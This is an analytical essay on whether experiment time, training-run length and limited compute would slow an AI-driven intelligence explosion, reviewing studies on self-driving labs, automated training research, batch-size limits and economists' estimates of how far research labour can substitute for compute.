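When people have already chosen the settings to vary and the property to measure, today's algorithms usually need several times fewer experiments than random search. Their advantage over a skilled scientist is probably smaller, and very few studies have measured it.

A far more capable reasoner could save experiments in ways that these tests don't allow, such as choosing different settings, inventing another measurement, or realising that someone had published the answer years ago. An algorithm that adjusted the temperature and nutrients of a bacterial culture would never have proposed using the bacteria's immune system to edit genes. Future AI could therefore exceed an acceleration factor of 6, but it could also fall short, because many research problems are harder to define than the ones in the benchmarks.

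How much such a reasoner could save depends on the problem. Suppose one of 1,000 samples has a useful property, and nothing anyone knows distinguishes it from the others. Even a very intelligent searcher will need about 500 tests on average to find it. If a known law predicts which sample it is, someone who understands the law needs only one test to confirm it. Kelly's examples, such as ageing, are problems where he thinks the necessary data do not exist. Yudkowsky's are problems where a simple law explains a great deal. Most research lies in between, and nobody can be sure how much a better reasoner could learn from existing data until one has tried.

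Counting experiments is also a poor way to measure learning, because a failed experiment may rule out a large group of bad options without improving the best result. *Return on Experiment* (2026) proposes measuring information per unit of cost instead:

RoE = ΔI / C

ΔI is the information gained, such as the reduction in the uncertainty of a model's predictions. C is the amount of time, materials, money or computing the experiment uses. Suppose a 40-day test reduces uncertainty by 30 per cent and a 4-day test reduces it by 6 per cent. The shorter test provides less information per experiment but twice as much per day (1.5 per cent against 0.75).

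Such a measure would come closer to what Yudkowsky and Kelly disagree about, since it could compare how much two reasoners learn from the same experiment. But it depends on how accurately the model estimates its own uncertainty. An overconfident model would appear to learn quickly, so the proposal requires laboratories to report how well their uncertainty estimates match the actual errors. The measure could also give a negative score to one of the most useful experiments in the project, because a surprising result that shows the model was wrong may increase its uncertainty.

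## Training runs, from ten minutes to several months

AI researchers have to wait for training runs, much as ceramics researchers have to wait for the furnace. A researcher may think of a change to a model in seconds, but has to train a model with that change to find out whether it helps. Runs last from seconds to several months. More equipment usually shortens a run, so researchers have some control over its length.

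### Ten-minute experiments

In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) let AI agents improve the code that trains three small models. Their main task, Parameter Golf, comes from an OpenAI contest. It allows ten minutes on eight Nvidia H100 chips to train a language model that fits into 16 megabytes, and another ten minutes to evaluate it. An agent reads the results of earlier trials, edits the code, submits a trial and receives a score. People set up the system but did not choose or repair any trials.

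The researchers split the length of a trial into four parts:

τ = τ_run + τ_eval + τ_queue + τ_log

These are the times for training, evaluation, waiting for a free machine, and recording the result. There is no separate term for the agent's thinking. When N agents submit trials, the throughput is:

T(N) = N × η / τ

Here η is the fraction of a perfect N-fold speedup that the agents achieve.

One agent working alone finished 2.26 trials an hour, or one every 26.5 minutes. If training and evaluation used their full 20 minutes, making everything else instant would speed up the loop by only a third. Some trials crashed, and the possible gain is larger if many ended early.

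Ten agents, each with its own speciality, finished 18.15 trials an hour, so η was 0.80. Because they shared chips and a queue, each agent took 33 minutes per trial instead of 26.5. Throughput still rose eightfold, so 200 trials take 11 hours with ten agents and 88 hours with one. The ten also got a better result from their first 200 trials, reducing the model's prediction error by 0.73 per cent, compared with 0.52 per cent for the single agent. Each arrangement ran only once, so part of that difference may be luck. Another 700 trials by the ten agents raised the improvement only to 0.81 per cent.

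The agents relied on learning from earlier trials. When Ning and colleagues hid the record of past results, the ten agents found 3 improvements in 200 trials instead of 16. This was partly because the best recipe was already close to the time limit for evaluation, which the agents couldn't tell without the record. They exceeded the limit in 61.5 per cent of trials, compared with 19 per cent when they had the record.

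In a second task, with a limit of 90 minutes per trial, an agent noticed that part of the model was running on slow code and switched to a faster version. Later trials trained on more text in the same time, and the model's benchmark score rose from 0.162 to 0.224. In the third task, the agents cut the training time of an image classifier from 26.4 to 25.1 seconds.

The agents combined known techniques and invented nothing as new as the Transformer, the design behind most current language models. Their trials were also short because the tasks had strict time limits, and a training method that does best in a ten-minute contest may not help a run that lasts for months.

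### How long frontier runs take

The original Transformer trained for 12 hours on 8 chips in 2017. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, trained for about two months on around 16,000 chips, according to a copy of an Epoch AI article on Longterm Wiki. The Llama run used about 2,000 times as many chips and lasted about 120 times as long.

Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that training times for the largest language models had grown by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020. If that trend has continued, the longest training runs now take more than seven months. Chan and colleagues give a looser figure of three months or more for 2026.

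Epoch AI also estimates that runs longer than about nine months don't pay. Suppose a developer wants a model ready by a certain date. Starting earlier gives the run more time, but it has to use older chips and algorithms. What matters is *effective compute*, meaning physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If T is the length of the run in years and g is the rate at which chips and algorithms improve, then:

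effective compute ∝ T × e^(−gT)

This is highest when T = 1/g. Epoch AI estimates that each year algorithms become 3 times as efficient and chips deliver 1.35 times as much computing for the same money. Together these give a g of about 1.4, so the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months, the same as Epoch AI's central estimate. Training times would reach that length around May 2027, though the plausible range is August 2025 to September 2029.

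The formula also shows that a developer loses fairly little by training for less time. A three-month run reaches about two thirds of the maximum effective compute, and the chips are free for other work during the five or six months before it starts. Faster progress favors shorter runs. If algorithms doubled in efficiency every month, the best length would fall to about six weeks.

Training also takes up only part of the time between one model and the next. *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a note from the research organisation Forethought, estimated that a frontier training run takes about three months and that frontier releases are one to two years apart. If AI did everything except training instantly, new generations would therefore arrive four to eight times as fast.

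Training has two main stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text. Developers then improve it with further training, including reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from the attempts that succeed. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) attributes most of the delay to training a new model and says that later improvements take much less time. The second stage has probably grown since then, because recent progress in mathematics and coding has relied on it, as Chan and colleagues note. Reinforcement learning also adds its own delay, since the model must finish an attempt, however long the task, before it can learn from the result.

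### The shortest possible run

Pretraining proceeds in steps. In each step, the model processes a batch of text, and the software measures its errors and slightly adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The next step needs the adjusted parameters, so it can't start until the previous one has finished. Developers can spread a batch over many chips, but they have to run the steps in sequence. The minimum duration is therefore:

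minimum duration = (D / B) × t

D is the number of training tokens (words or pieces of words), B is the largest useful batch, and t is the shortest time per step.

Suppose a developer trains a model on 15 trillion tokens in batches of 60 million. The run then has 250,000 steps and takes about 2.9 days at one second per step. A three-month run with the same number of steps would take 31 seconds per step. Most of that time would go to arithmetic that could be split among more chips, so such a run takes months mainly because the developer has too few chips.

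How short could a step be? Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, calculate a limit. A model passes text through a series of layers, each of which needs the output of the one before. In their simplified model, each layer requires two matrix multiplications on the way forward and two on the way back, when the software works out how to adjust the parameters. The shortest step therefore takes:

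t = 4 × L × t_L

L is the number of layers, and t_L is the minimum delay for one multiplication, taken to be 9 microseconds. This covers both starting the calculation on a chip and communicating with other chips. With 100 layers, a step takes at least 3.6 milliseconds.

| Batch size (tokens) | Steps for 15 trillion tokens | At 1 second per step | At 3.6 milliseconds per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 million | 3.75 million | 43 days | 3 hours 45 minutes |
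| 36 million | 417,000 | 4.8 days | 25 minutes |
| 60 million | 250,000 | 2.9 days | 15 minutes |

The last column is an absolute minimum that would be impractical to reach. A developer would need an enormous number of chips, most of which would spend their time waiting for data.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate how large a three-month run can get before this becomes a problem. Above about 2 × 10²⁸ arithmetic operations (FLOP), H100 chips would become noticeably less efficient because moving data takes too long. That was about 100 times the largest run at the time, and they expected developers to reach it in roughly three years if growth continued. Above about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, the steps alone would take more than three months, however many chips the developer had.

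They stress that these figures are rough and depend most on the batch size. In their formula, batches ten times larger allow runs with 100 times as much computing, because larger models have more parameters and also need more tokens. Cutting the delay per multiplication to a tenth would have the same effect, but they doubt it could be cut further with anything like present networks. Their main estimates assume that the useful batch size grows slowly as models get larger. Under a more optimistic assumption, based on data from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, chips would stay efficient in runs of up to about 3 × 10³³ FLOP.

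### How large a batch is useful?

A larger batch gives a more accurate estimate of how to adjust the parameters. At some point the estimate is accurate enough, and enlarging the batch further barely reduces the number of steps. *Power Lines* (2025) describes the tradeoff with a *critical batch size*, B_crit. If D_min is the fewest tokens and S_min the fewest steps with which a model can reach a given quality, then:

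tokens needed = D_min × (1 + B / B_crit)

steps needed = S_min × (1 + B_crit / B)

At the critical batch size, a run needs twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum number of tokens. With batches a tenth as large, it needs 11 times the minimum number of steps but only 1.1 times the minimum number of tokens. With batches ten times as large, it needs 1.1 times the minimum number of steps but 11 times the minimum number of tokens. A run needs at least S_min steps, however large its batches are.

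*Power Lines* quotes a fit in which the critical batch size is 22.91 × D^0.47, which gives about 36 million for D = 15 trillion tokens. Compared with training at that size, training with the illustration's batch of 60 million would take a fifth fewer steps but a third more tokens. However, the fit comes from a model with 302 million parameters, so it may not hold for models hundreds of times larger.

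Newer papers disagree about how to set the batch size. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) keeps the idea of a critical batch size and cites evidence that it grows mainly with the number of training tokens. *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) argues that the original explanation no longer fits current pretraining and proposes a different relation between tokens and steps. The largest useful batch size is therefore the least certain number in estimates of a training run's minimum duration.

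The best batch size may also shrink as developers run out of new text. Min (2026), in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, trained models on the same text repeatedly. Small batches worked better, probably because their less accurate adjustments kept the models from memorising the text. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters and a billion tokens of text, the best batch contained about 262,000 tokens. Rules based on a single pass through the text give a batch three to five times as large. Min extrapolates that a model with 70 billion parameters, trained this way on 10 trillion different tokens, could take more than 20 years to reach its best result.

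No developer would wait that long, and most of the time is avoidable. In Min's experiments, reshuffling the documents on each pass and changing how the model handles its vocabulary reduced the penalty for large batches. Before these changes, an eightfold increase in batch size raised the best loss, which is lower when the model predicts text better, from 2.977 to 3.124. With the changes, it raised the loss from 2.946 to 3.030, little more than half the earlier increase, and the large-batch run needed only about a ninth as many steps as the small-batch run.

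### Do small runs predict large ones?

Large runs are slow and expensive, so researchers test most ideas on small models first. A small run can give misleading results, as the 100-cycle battery test can.

Suppose one new method halves the computing needed at any scale. A second needs 1.2 times as much computing as the old method in a small run of 10¹⁸ FLOP, but its efficiency relative to the old method rises by a factor of 1.5 with every tenfold increase in the size of the run. A researcher who tested both only at the small scale would reject the second method. Yet at 10²⁴ FLOP, the second method would be more than nine times as efficient as the old method and nearly five times as efficient as the first.

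Something like this may have happened with the Transformer. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compares it with the LSTM, an older design for processing text. In the paper's experiments, the LSTM needed about 8 times as much computing as the Transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Gundlach and colleagues estimate by extrapolation that, at the computing budgets of 2023, even an early Transformer would be 352 times as efficient as the LSTM.

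They wanted to explain an earlier estimate that algorithms had become 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. For small models, they could account for less than a hundredfold gain. For 2023 budgets, they could account for 3,360-fold:

| Change | Gain at 2023 scale | Does the gain depend on scale? |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352 times | yes |
| Better balance of model size and data | 3.7 times | yes |
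| Other changes combined | 2.6 times | little or not at all |

The first two make up 88 per cent of the total on a logarithmic scale, which treats every doubling as equal. The second also shows how small experiments can mislead a whole field. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to spend extra computing mostly on larger models and less on more data. Later researchers found that this advice was wrong, partly because the experiments behind it were small. At the scales Kaplan's team had tested, their rule worked about as well as the correct one, and it fell behind only in much larger runs.

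Gundlach and colleagues also had to extrapolate from small runs. Their Transformers had at most 29 million parameters, and a small error in the measured trend would greatly change the 352-fold figure. They acknowledge that better settings for the LSTM might narrow its gap with the Transformer. The earlier estimate is also 6.5 times their total, and better data and other untested changes might explain the difference.

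Many other improvements worked about equally well at every size tested, so small runs are good enough for some research. But testing changes one at a time can overstate their combined effect. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold improvement over the LSTM, but all the changes together produced only a 7.9-fold improvement.

Researchers can catch ideas that work better at larger scales by training models of several sizes and extending the trend. These runs can happen in parallel, so each round takes as long as its largest run. Making that run larger makes the extrapolation safer but lengthens the wait. Chan and colleagues think more research could improve such extrapolations, but consider it unsettled whether the experiments must grow along with frontier runs. If they must, a shortage of computing power could stop an intelligence explosion however fast AI systems think. Cunningham,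 Althoff and colleagues (2026) also point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that algorithmic progress has historically depended on growing computing power. Past progress may therefore be a poor guide to what AI researchers could achieve with a fixed number of chips.

### Would retraining stop an intelligence explosion?

Researchers who find a better algorithm may then have to train a new model to benefit from it. If each generation takes three months to train, could AI progress still accelerate?

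A self-described rough note from Forethought concludes that software progress could still accelerate if each new model has to be trained, though more slowly. The note counts one doubling each time algorithms need half as much computing to produce an equally capable model. It estimates, with great uncertainty, that after AI takes over the research, about five doublings would make software progress twice as fast. For the whole cycle to go twice as fast, training must also take half the time. A developer can achieve this by using one more doubling to train an equally capable model with half the computing, instead of a better model with the same amount. Progress then becomes twice as fast after six doublings instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20 per cent longer. If one doubling were enough without retraining, two would be needed with it, a much larger delay.

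This calculation assumes that developers shorten their runs gradually as progress speeds up. Forethought also modelled a more sudden change, in which AI takes over the research when training still takes 100 days and algorithms are already improving about ten times as fast as in 2025. Half of the computing power goes to research and half to continued training. The new training adds to what the model has already had, so it makes little difference at first. Total effective training reaches 2.5 times the original amount after 100 days and 13 times after 200 days.

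The table gives the number of months until software quality becomes infinite in the model. The rows also differ in how fast software improves at the start.

| Doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run lasts 30 days | First run lasts 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

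Retraining roughly triples the time an intelligence explosion takes if the first training run lasts 100 days, and doubles it if the run lasts 30. Forethought concludes that an explosion would probably take more than ten months unless training runs become shorter before it begins or AI can improve a lot without retraining.

Software cannot become infinitely good, and the model reaches infinity only because retraining can become arbitrarily fast. Ord proved that any fixed minimum time for each generation rules this out. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formulas can be used to estimate that minimum. Forethought's first run uses 10²⁹ FLOP and lasts 100 days. With batches of 4 million tokens and 100 layers, its steps take at least six days. If each doubling in efficiency halves the computing needed, the length of the run also halves each time on the same chips. The minimum falls more slowly, by a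 factor of 1.4 per doubling, because a smaller run still has many steps. The run would reach the minimum after about eight doublings, when it takes roughly nine hours.

The chips would become inefficient well before that, so the real minimum would be longer. But even a minimum of several days would allow dozens of generations a year. On these assumptions, the number of steps is a much weaker limit than the number of chips.

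Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that the best algorithms may owe their advantage to scale. If so, they will help less in smaller runs, and a developer who uses a gain in efficiency to shrink a run will lose part of the gain. Forethought assumes no such loss. The loss would be slight for a single halving, but it could add up over eight.

### Ways round retraining

A developer can overlap its training runs. If it starts a three-month run every month, it gets a new model every month. But each run gets only a third of the chips, and each model's algorithms are still three months old when it is ready.

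It can also continue training an existing model, as in Forethought's calculation. This keeps most of the value of the original run and works best for improvements in data or training methods. The old parameters may be useless in a new architecture. For example, more training could not have turned an LSTM into a Transformer, and Gundlach and colleagues estimate that this change brought the largest gain of all. The most valuable discoveries may therefore require a new run from the beginning.

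Other improvements need no new pretraining. Developers can give a model better tools and instructions, fine-tune it, or make it run on less computing power. Forethought treats some of these improvements as almost immediate. Reducing the computing power each model needs would let the same chips run more AI researchers at once. Chan and colleagues list repeatedly improving the same model as a possible way to avoid long training runs, but say it is unclear how far this can go.

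One such change, teaching models to reason at length before answering, improved them as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would have, according to an estimate that Gundlach and colleagues cite. The models need much more compute for each answer, which matters to a developer whose AI researchers and experiments run on the same chips.

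## Can more thinking replace more computing?

AI systems that do research need the same chips as their experiments. Suppose a developer could run as many of these AI researchers as it wanted, but only on a cluster that it could not expand. It would have plenty of *research labour* (thinking, coding and supervising, whether people or AI systems do it) but would be short of *research compute* (the computing power used for experiments, rather than for final training runs or serving users). Whether its algorithms would improve faster and faster depends on how far extra thinking can make up for the experiments it can't run. Economists have long studied the same question about workers and machines, and several have applied their methods to AI.

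### A formula for research effort

The economists Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a standard formula in which both inputs contribute to research effort:

F = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

F is effective research effort, K is research compute, L is research labour, and γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight of compute. We measure F, K and L relative to today, so each equals 1 now, and an F of 3 means three times today's effort. When γ is 0.5, one per cent more compute or one per cent more labour raises F by about half a per cent.

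The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input replaces the other, and ρ expresses the same information in the form the formula uses. When σ is above 1, labour and compute are *substitutes*, and enough labour can raise F without limit even if compute stays fixed. When σ is below 1, they are *complements*, and the amount of compute limits how far labour can raise F. When σ is 0, extra labour is useless without a proportional increase in compute. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes F = K^γ × L^(1−γ), which economists call Cobb-Douglas. Extra labour then always helps, but by a diminishing amount. With equal weights and compute fixed, a hundred times the labour gives ten times the effort.

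Amdahl's law is the case where σ is 0.5. Then ρ is −1, and with compute fixed at 1 the formula becomes:

F = 1 / (γ + (1 − γ)/L)

This is Amdahl's formula, with L as the speedup and γ as the share of the time that doesn't get faster. For the chemist with the four-day furnace, γ is 0.4 and the limit is again 2.5. Amdahl's law assumes that a project needs the same furnace or computer time however good the thinking is. With a higher σ, researchers can use abundant thinking to reduce the furnace or computer time they need.

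### The maximum speed on a fixed number of chips

If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows. With compute fixed at 1, only the compute term is left, so F approaches a ceiling:

maximum F = γ^(1/ρ)

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a note by Tom Davidson, uses this ceiling to reconstruct an argument from Epoch AI. Epoch's researchers had cited an estimate that σ is 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing, which makes ρ about −0.4. With equal weights, the ceiling is 0.5^(−2.5), or 5.7. An unlimited number of AI researchers could therefore make research only about six times as fast as it is today. (Without rounding ρ, the answer is closer to five.)

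The table shows F for other values of σ, with compute fixed and both weights at 0.5.

| σ | ρ | Twice the labour | 10 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (Amdahl's law) | −1 | 1.33 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 1.38 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 1.40 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 0 | 1.41 | 3.2 | 32 | no limit |

Doubling the labour gives almost the same result in every row, although the ceilings range from 2 to infinity. A company that has made only modest changes to its mix of staff and chips would therefore have trouble telling which row describes it.

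The ceiling also depends heavily on γ, and equal weights are only an assumption. If ρ is −0.4, the ceiling is 5.7 with equal weights, 2.8 if compute has a weight of two thirds, and 32 if compute has a weight of a quarter. Finding research methods that rely less on computing could therefore raise the ceiling as much as a higher σ would.

### What an explosion would require

Research that runs six times faster does not necessarily keep accelerating, because each new improvement may be harder to find than the last. Whitfill and Wu describe the improvement of algorithms with a second formula:

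Ȧ = θ × A^φ × F^λ

A is the quality of the algorithms, Ȧ is the rate at which it rises, and θ is a scaling constant. The exponent λ is at most 1, and a lower value means that researchers working at the same time duplicate more of each other's work. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects future progress. If φ is 1, constant research effort improves algorithms by the same percentage every year, but if φ is lower, that percentage shrinks as the easier ideas run out.

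The feedback loop comes from research labour, which includes AI researchers:

L = H + A × K_inf / c

H is human labour, K_inf is the computing power available for running AI researchers, and c is the computing power each one needs. Better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, who then improve the algorithms again. Whitfill and Wu hold the number of chips fixed and work out when this loop leads to explosive growth.

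| Elasticity | Condition for explosive growth |
|---|---|
| σ above 1 | φ + λ > 1 |
| σ exactly 1 | φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1 |
| σ below 1 | φ > 1 |

Suppose φ is 0.5, λ is 0.8 and γ is 0.5. If σ is above 1, the sum is 1.3 and growth explodes. If σ is exactly 1, the sum is 0.9 and progress gradually slows. If σ is below 1, F eventually gets close to its ceiling and more AI researchers hardly help. Progress can then accelerate only if each discovery makes the next one easier, so that φ exceeds 1. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible because a constant number of human researchers would then be enough for an explosion.

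These formulas account for the amount of compute but not the minimum time an experiment takes. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, point out that even infinitely many copies of a top researcher could not make infinite progress in five minutes, because they would have to wait for experiments to finish. With a high σ, a developer could make great progress without more chips, but each serial round of experiments would still take time.

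### Estimates from four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu's paper contains the first empirical estimate of σ for frontier AI research. They reasoned that a company trying to keep its costs down will use more compute per employee when compute becomes cheaper relative to wages. The strength of this response reveals σ:

ln(K/H) = constant + σ × ln(w/r)

Here w is the average wage and r is the price of a unit of compute. If the price of compute halves relative to wages and companies then use twice as much of it per employee, σ is 1. If they use four times as much, σ is 2.

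The data consist of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Staff numbers come from the business database PitchBook and include people who do no research. Wages come partly from financial statements and partly from job advertisements and salary websites. Compute prices are the cost of renting the chips each company was probably using at the time.

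Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute. The Information, a technology news site, had reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024. They applied that ratio to every company in every year and describe the result as their coarsest variable.

With raw compute as the input, the estimate of σ is 2.58, which means that when compute became half as expensive relative to wages, companies used about six times as much of it per employee. Labour and compute would then be strong substitutes, and an explosion on a fixed number of chips would be possible if φ + λ exceeded 1.

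But a given amount of compute may become less useful for research as the largest models grow. A researcher who needs to test ideas at close to full scale will care about how many such tests the cluster can run. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried the number of near-frontier experiments as the input instead:

E = x × K_res / K_tra

K_res is research compute and K_tra is training compute. x measures how far researchers can extrapolate from smaller runs, so it is 1,000 if an experiment a thousandth of the full size is good enough. With this input, the estimate of σ is −0.10. The formula doesn't allow a negative value, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is near zero, labour and experiments are nearly perfect complements, and more thinking without more experiments would achieve almost nothing.

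The estimates differ because chips became cheaper while the largest training runs became more expensive. Suppose the price of compute halves, the largest training run uses ten times as much compute, and a company keeps the same staff at the same wages but buys ten times as much research compute. If we measure its research in raw compute, it buys ten times as much at half the price, which implies a σ of about 3.3. If we measure it in near-frontier experiments, the price rises fivefold, because each experiment needs ten times as much compute at half the price. The company still runs the same number of these experiments, which implies a σ of zero.

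Whitfill and Wu don't claim to know which description is right. They have better data for raw compute. However, taking the size of training runs into account changed the estimate enormously, which should not have happened if raw compute were the right input.

The assumption that research compute is always a third of training compute is a particular problem for the estimate based on experiments. It means the number of near-frontier experiments never changes, so Whitfill and Wu had to estimate the effect of a constant input from how staff numbers moved with prices. They warn that this estimate "could be badly wrong".

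Later evidence makes the ratio look doubtful. Cunningham and colleagues, a group that includes both Whitfill and Wu, cite an estimate that experiments took 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs took 10 per cent. By that estimate, experiments used nine times as much compute as training, rather than a third as much, although the two figures may define research differently. The error would not affect either estimate of σ if the ratio was wrong by the same factor every year, but a ratio that changed over the decade would affect both.

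Whitfill and Wu also repeated the analysis with different data and methods.

| Version | σ with raw compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to correct for bias | 2.77 | 0.13 |

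They call the results qualitatively similar in every version. That is fair for experiments, but with the different compute prices, the estimate for raw compute falls below 1, which would make labour and compute complements. The difference from 1 is about the size of the statistical error. With equal weights, a σ of 0.89 would still put the ceiling at more than 300 times today's pace. Even so, the case for an explosion depends on how one calculates chip prices.

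The other caveats apply to both estimates. Four companies are a very small sample, and much of the variation comes from all four scaling up at once. Wages and computing may both have risen because researchers became more productive, and that could look like substitution. The analysis also treats all researchers as equally good and assumes σ is constant.

### Epoch AI's objection and Forethought's reply

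Epoch AI, as quoted by Davidson, argues that if thinking and experiments are complements, faster software progress can last only until compute becomes the bottleneck. Epoch's researchers knew of no good estimate of σ for AI research, so they used the manufacturing figure as an example and said that at 0.7 the acceleration would end before efficiency had improved tenfold. Davidson wasn't sure how they arrived at that number.

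Epoch AI's earlier *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* raises a similar concern. It notes that hardware and software have historically improved at similar rates, possibly because better hardware allowed researchers to explore more complex algorithms. If so, software would improve more slowly without better hardware.

Davidson expects σ to be higher in AI research than in manufacturing, because AI researchers can test ideas on small models and a washing-machine factory has no equivalent. Studies of factories also cover a narrow range. The ratio of labour to capital in them typically varies by a factor of about two, whereas an intelligence explosion could multiply research labour by many thousands. This is a good reason to distrust the sixfold ceiling, but it doesn't show that the real ceiling is higher, since σ could also turn out to be lower in AI research.

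He also points out that substitution tends to look easier in estimates that cover longer periods. The economist Charles Jones has suggested that companies can't make good use of a sudden influx of workers at first, but eventually invent production methods that suit the larger workforce. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers might do this in days or weeks. Substitution probably gets easier with time, but Davidson's timescale is much less certain, because developers have to test new research methods too, just as the battery researchers had to run cells to failure before they could trust a shorter test.

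The most important disagreement is about small experiments. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can train twice as many models of a given ability, so researchers can run more experiments without more chips. A sceptic can reply that researchers need near-frontier experiments, and that better algorithms don't let them run more of those. Davidson responds that the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen over the past ten years, because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of AI chips. He argues that algorithmic progress should have slowed if these experiments were essential, but that it did not slow.

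This is strong evidence against a σ near zero, but it doesn't show what would happen if the largest runs stopped growing. Some algorithms bring larger gains in larger runs, so the growth in run size may have kept measured progress high. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a review by a University of Chicago team, which found that the largest algorithmic advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. Davidson's reply therefore works for improvements that researchers can test on small models, but it is weakest for changes as large as the Transformer.

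With abundant thinking, AI researchers could also design better experiments, drop weak ideas before testing them, and stop each run as soon as the result was clear. Self-driving laboratories have made savings of this kind, typically sixfold, which is consistent with a ceiling of six. But those savings were measured against choosing experiments at random, not against expert researchers.

Economic estimates of σ measure the effect of adding workers, but AIs doing research could also become smarter and faster. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that AI progress would be six times faster if every researcher were as good as the best one at the company. The formula leaves out the effect of better researchers, but eight guesses are weak evidence of its size.

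Davidson's last argument is that developers need only one low-compute way to improve AI. They might improve the training data, the tools that models use or the code that runs them, and concentrate on whichever works best. This seems right, but the gains from each approach can run out. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of code that already uses half of a chip's capacity, so it can become at most twice as fast. They also consider two necessary processes that each account for half of the computing. Eliminating the computing for one only halves the total, in line with Amdahl's law. They therefore expect AI to cause growth spurts that may stall when progress depends on a part that AI cannot yet improve.

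His preferred range for ρ, between −0.2 and 0, comes mostly from intuition about the ceiling on research speed. After talking to AI researchers, he finds a ceiling below ten times today's pace implausible and one below thirty times fairly implausible. This comes close to assuming the conclusion, and he accepts that a sceptic could simply believe the ceiling is low. He adds that within this range compute would make little difference early in an explosion. But in the table above, a thousandfold increase in labour speeds up research 10 times when ρ is −0.2 and 32 times when it is 0, which is already a threefold difference.

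Davidson very tentatively estimates a 10 to 40 per cent chance that effective compute for training could rise at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware.

### An explosion may fail even without a ceiling

Davidson also writes that if σ were 1, research returns would be "comfortably good enough" for an explosion. Ho and Whitfill's calculation contradicts this. They use a number called the *returns to research effort*:

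r = λ / (1 − φ)

If r is 2, doubling the research input makes software four times as efficient. When AI has automated research and compute for experiments doesn't matter, progress accelerates if r is above 1. When σ is exactly 1, the requirement becomes:

(1 − γ) × r > 1

Ho and Whitfill estimate γ from the share of AI companies' research spending that goes to compute, which should equal γ if a company divides its budget well. They put this share at about two thirds. The returns then shrink to a third of their original value, and all of the estimates fall below 1.

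Chan and colleagues use the original central estimates from the same work, which put r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three fields of AI. They calculate that if r stayed in that range and no other bottleneck appeared, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation. Ho and Whitfill's adjustment lowers the range to between 0.4 and 0.6, and progress would slow down instead.

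If σ is 1, an explosion requires r to exceed 3 when compute has a weight of two thirds, or 2 when it has a weight of one half. Few estimates are that high. Epoch AI's best data come from the chess program Stockfish, whose developers record how much each change improves its play. Those data give an r of 0.83. Davidson co-wrote an estimate of r for AI software that ranges from 1 to 4. His optimism about this case is therefore justified only if r is near the top of that range or compute has a much smaller weight.

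Ho and Whitfill call all these numbers shaky. They measured research input partly by counting published papers, which misses ideas borrowed from other fields. The Transformer, for example, uses a technique inspired by work on computer vision.

### Estimates from 2026

Cunningham and colleagues avoid choosing a value for σ. In their model, AI progress can sustain an acceleration without more chips or people if the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

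return to research × effect of AI capability on research effort × effect of better algorithms on capability > 1

One estimate puts the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, a model's score rises by about 6.5 points for each unit increase in the natural log of algorithmic efficiency, so doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. Multiplying the return to research, this 6.5-point effect and the proportional gain in research productivity per point gives a result above 1 only if each point raises productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent.

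The actual productivity gain per point appears to be lower than 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, scores 16 points higher than the company's best model of February 2025. At 15 per cent per point, compounded, productivity would have risen about ninefold. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain from AI, or 9 per cent per point, and Cunningham and colleagues consider even that very likely too high.

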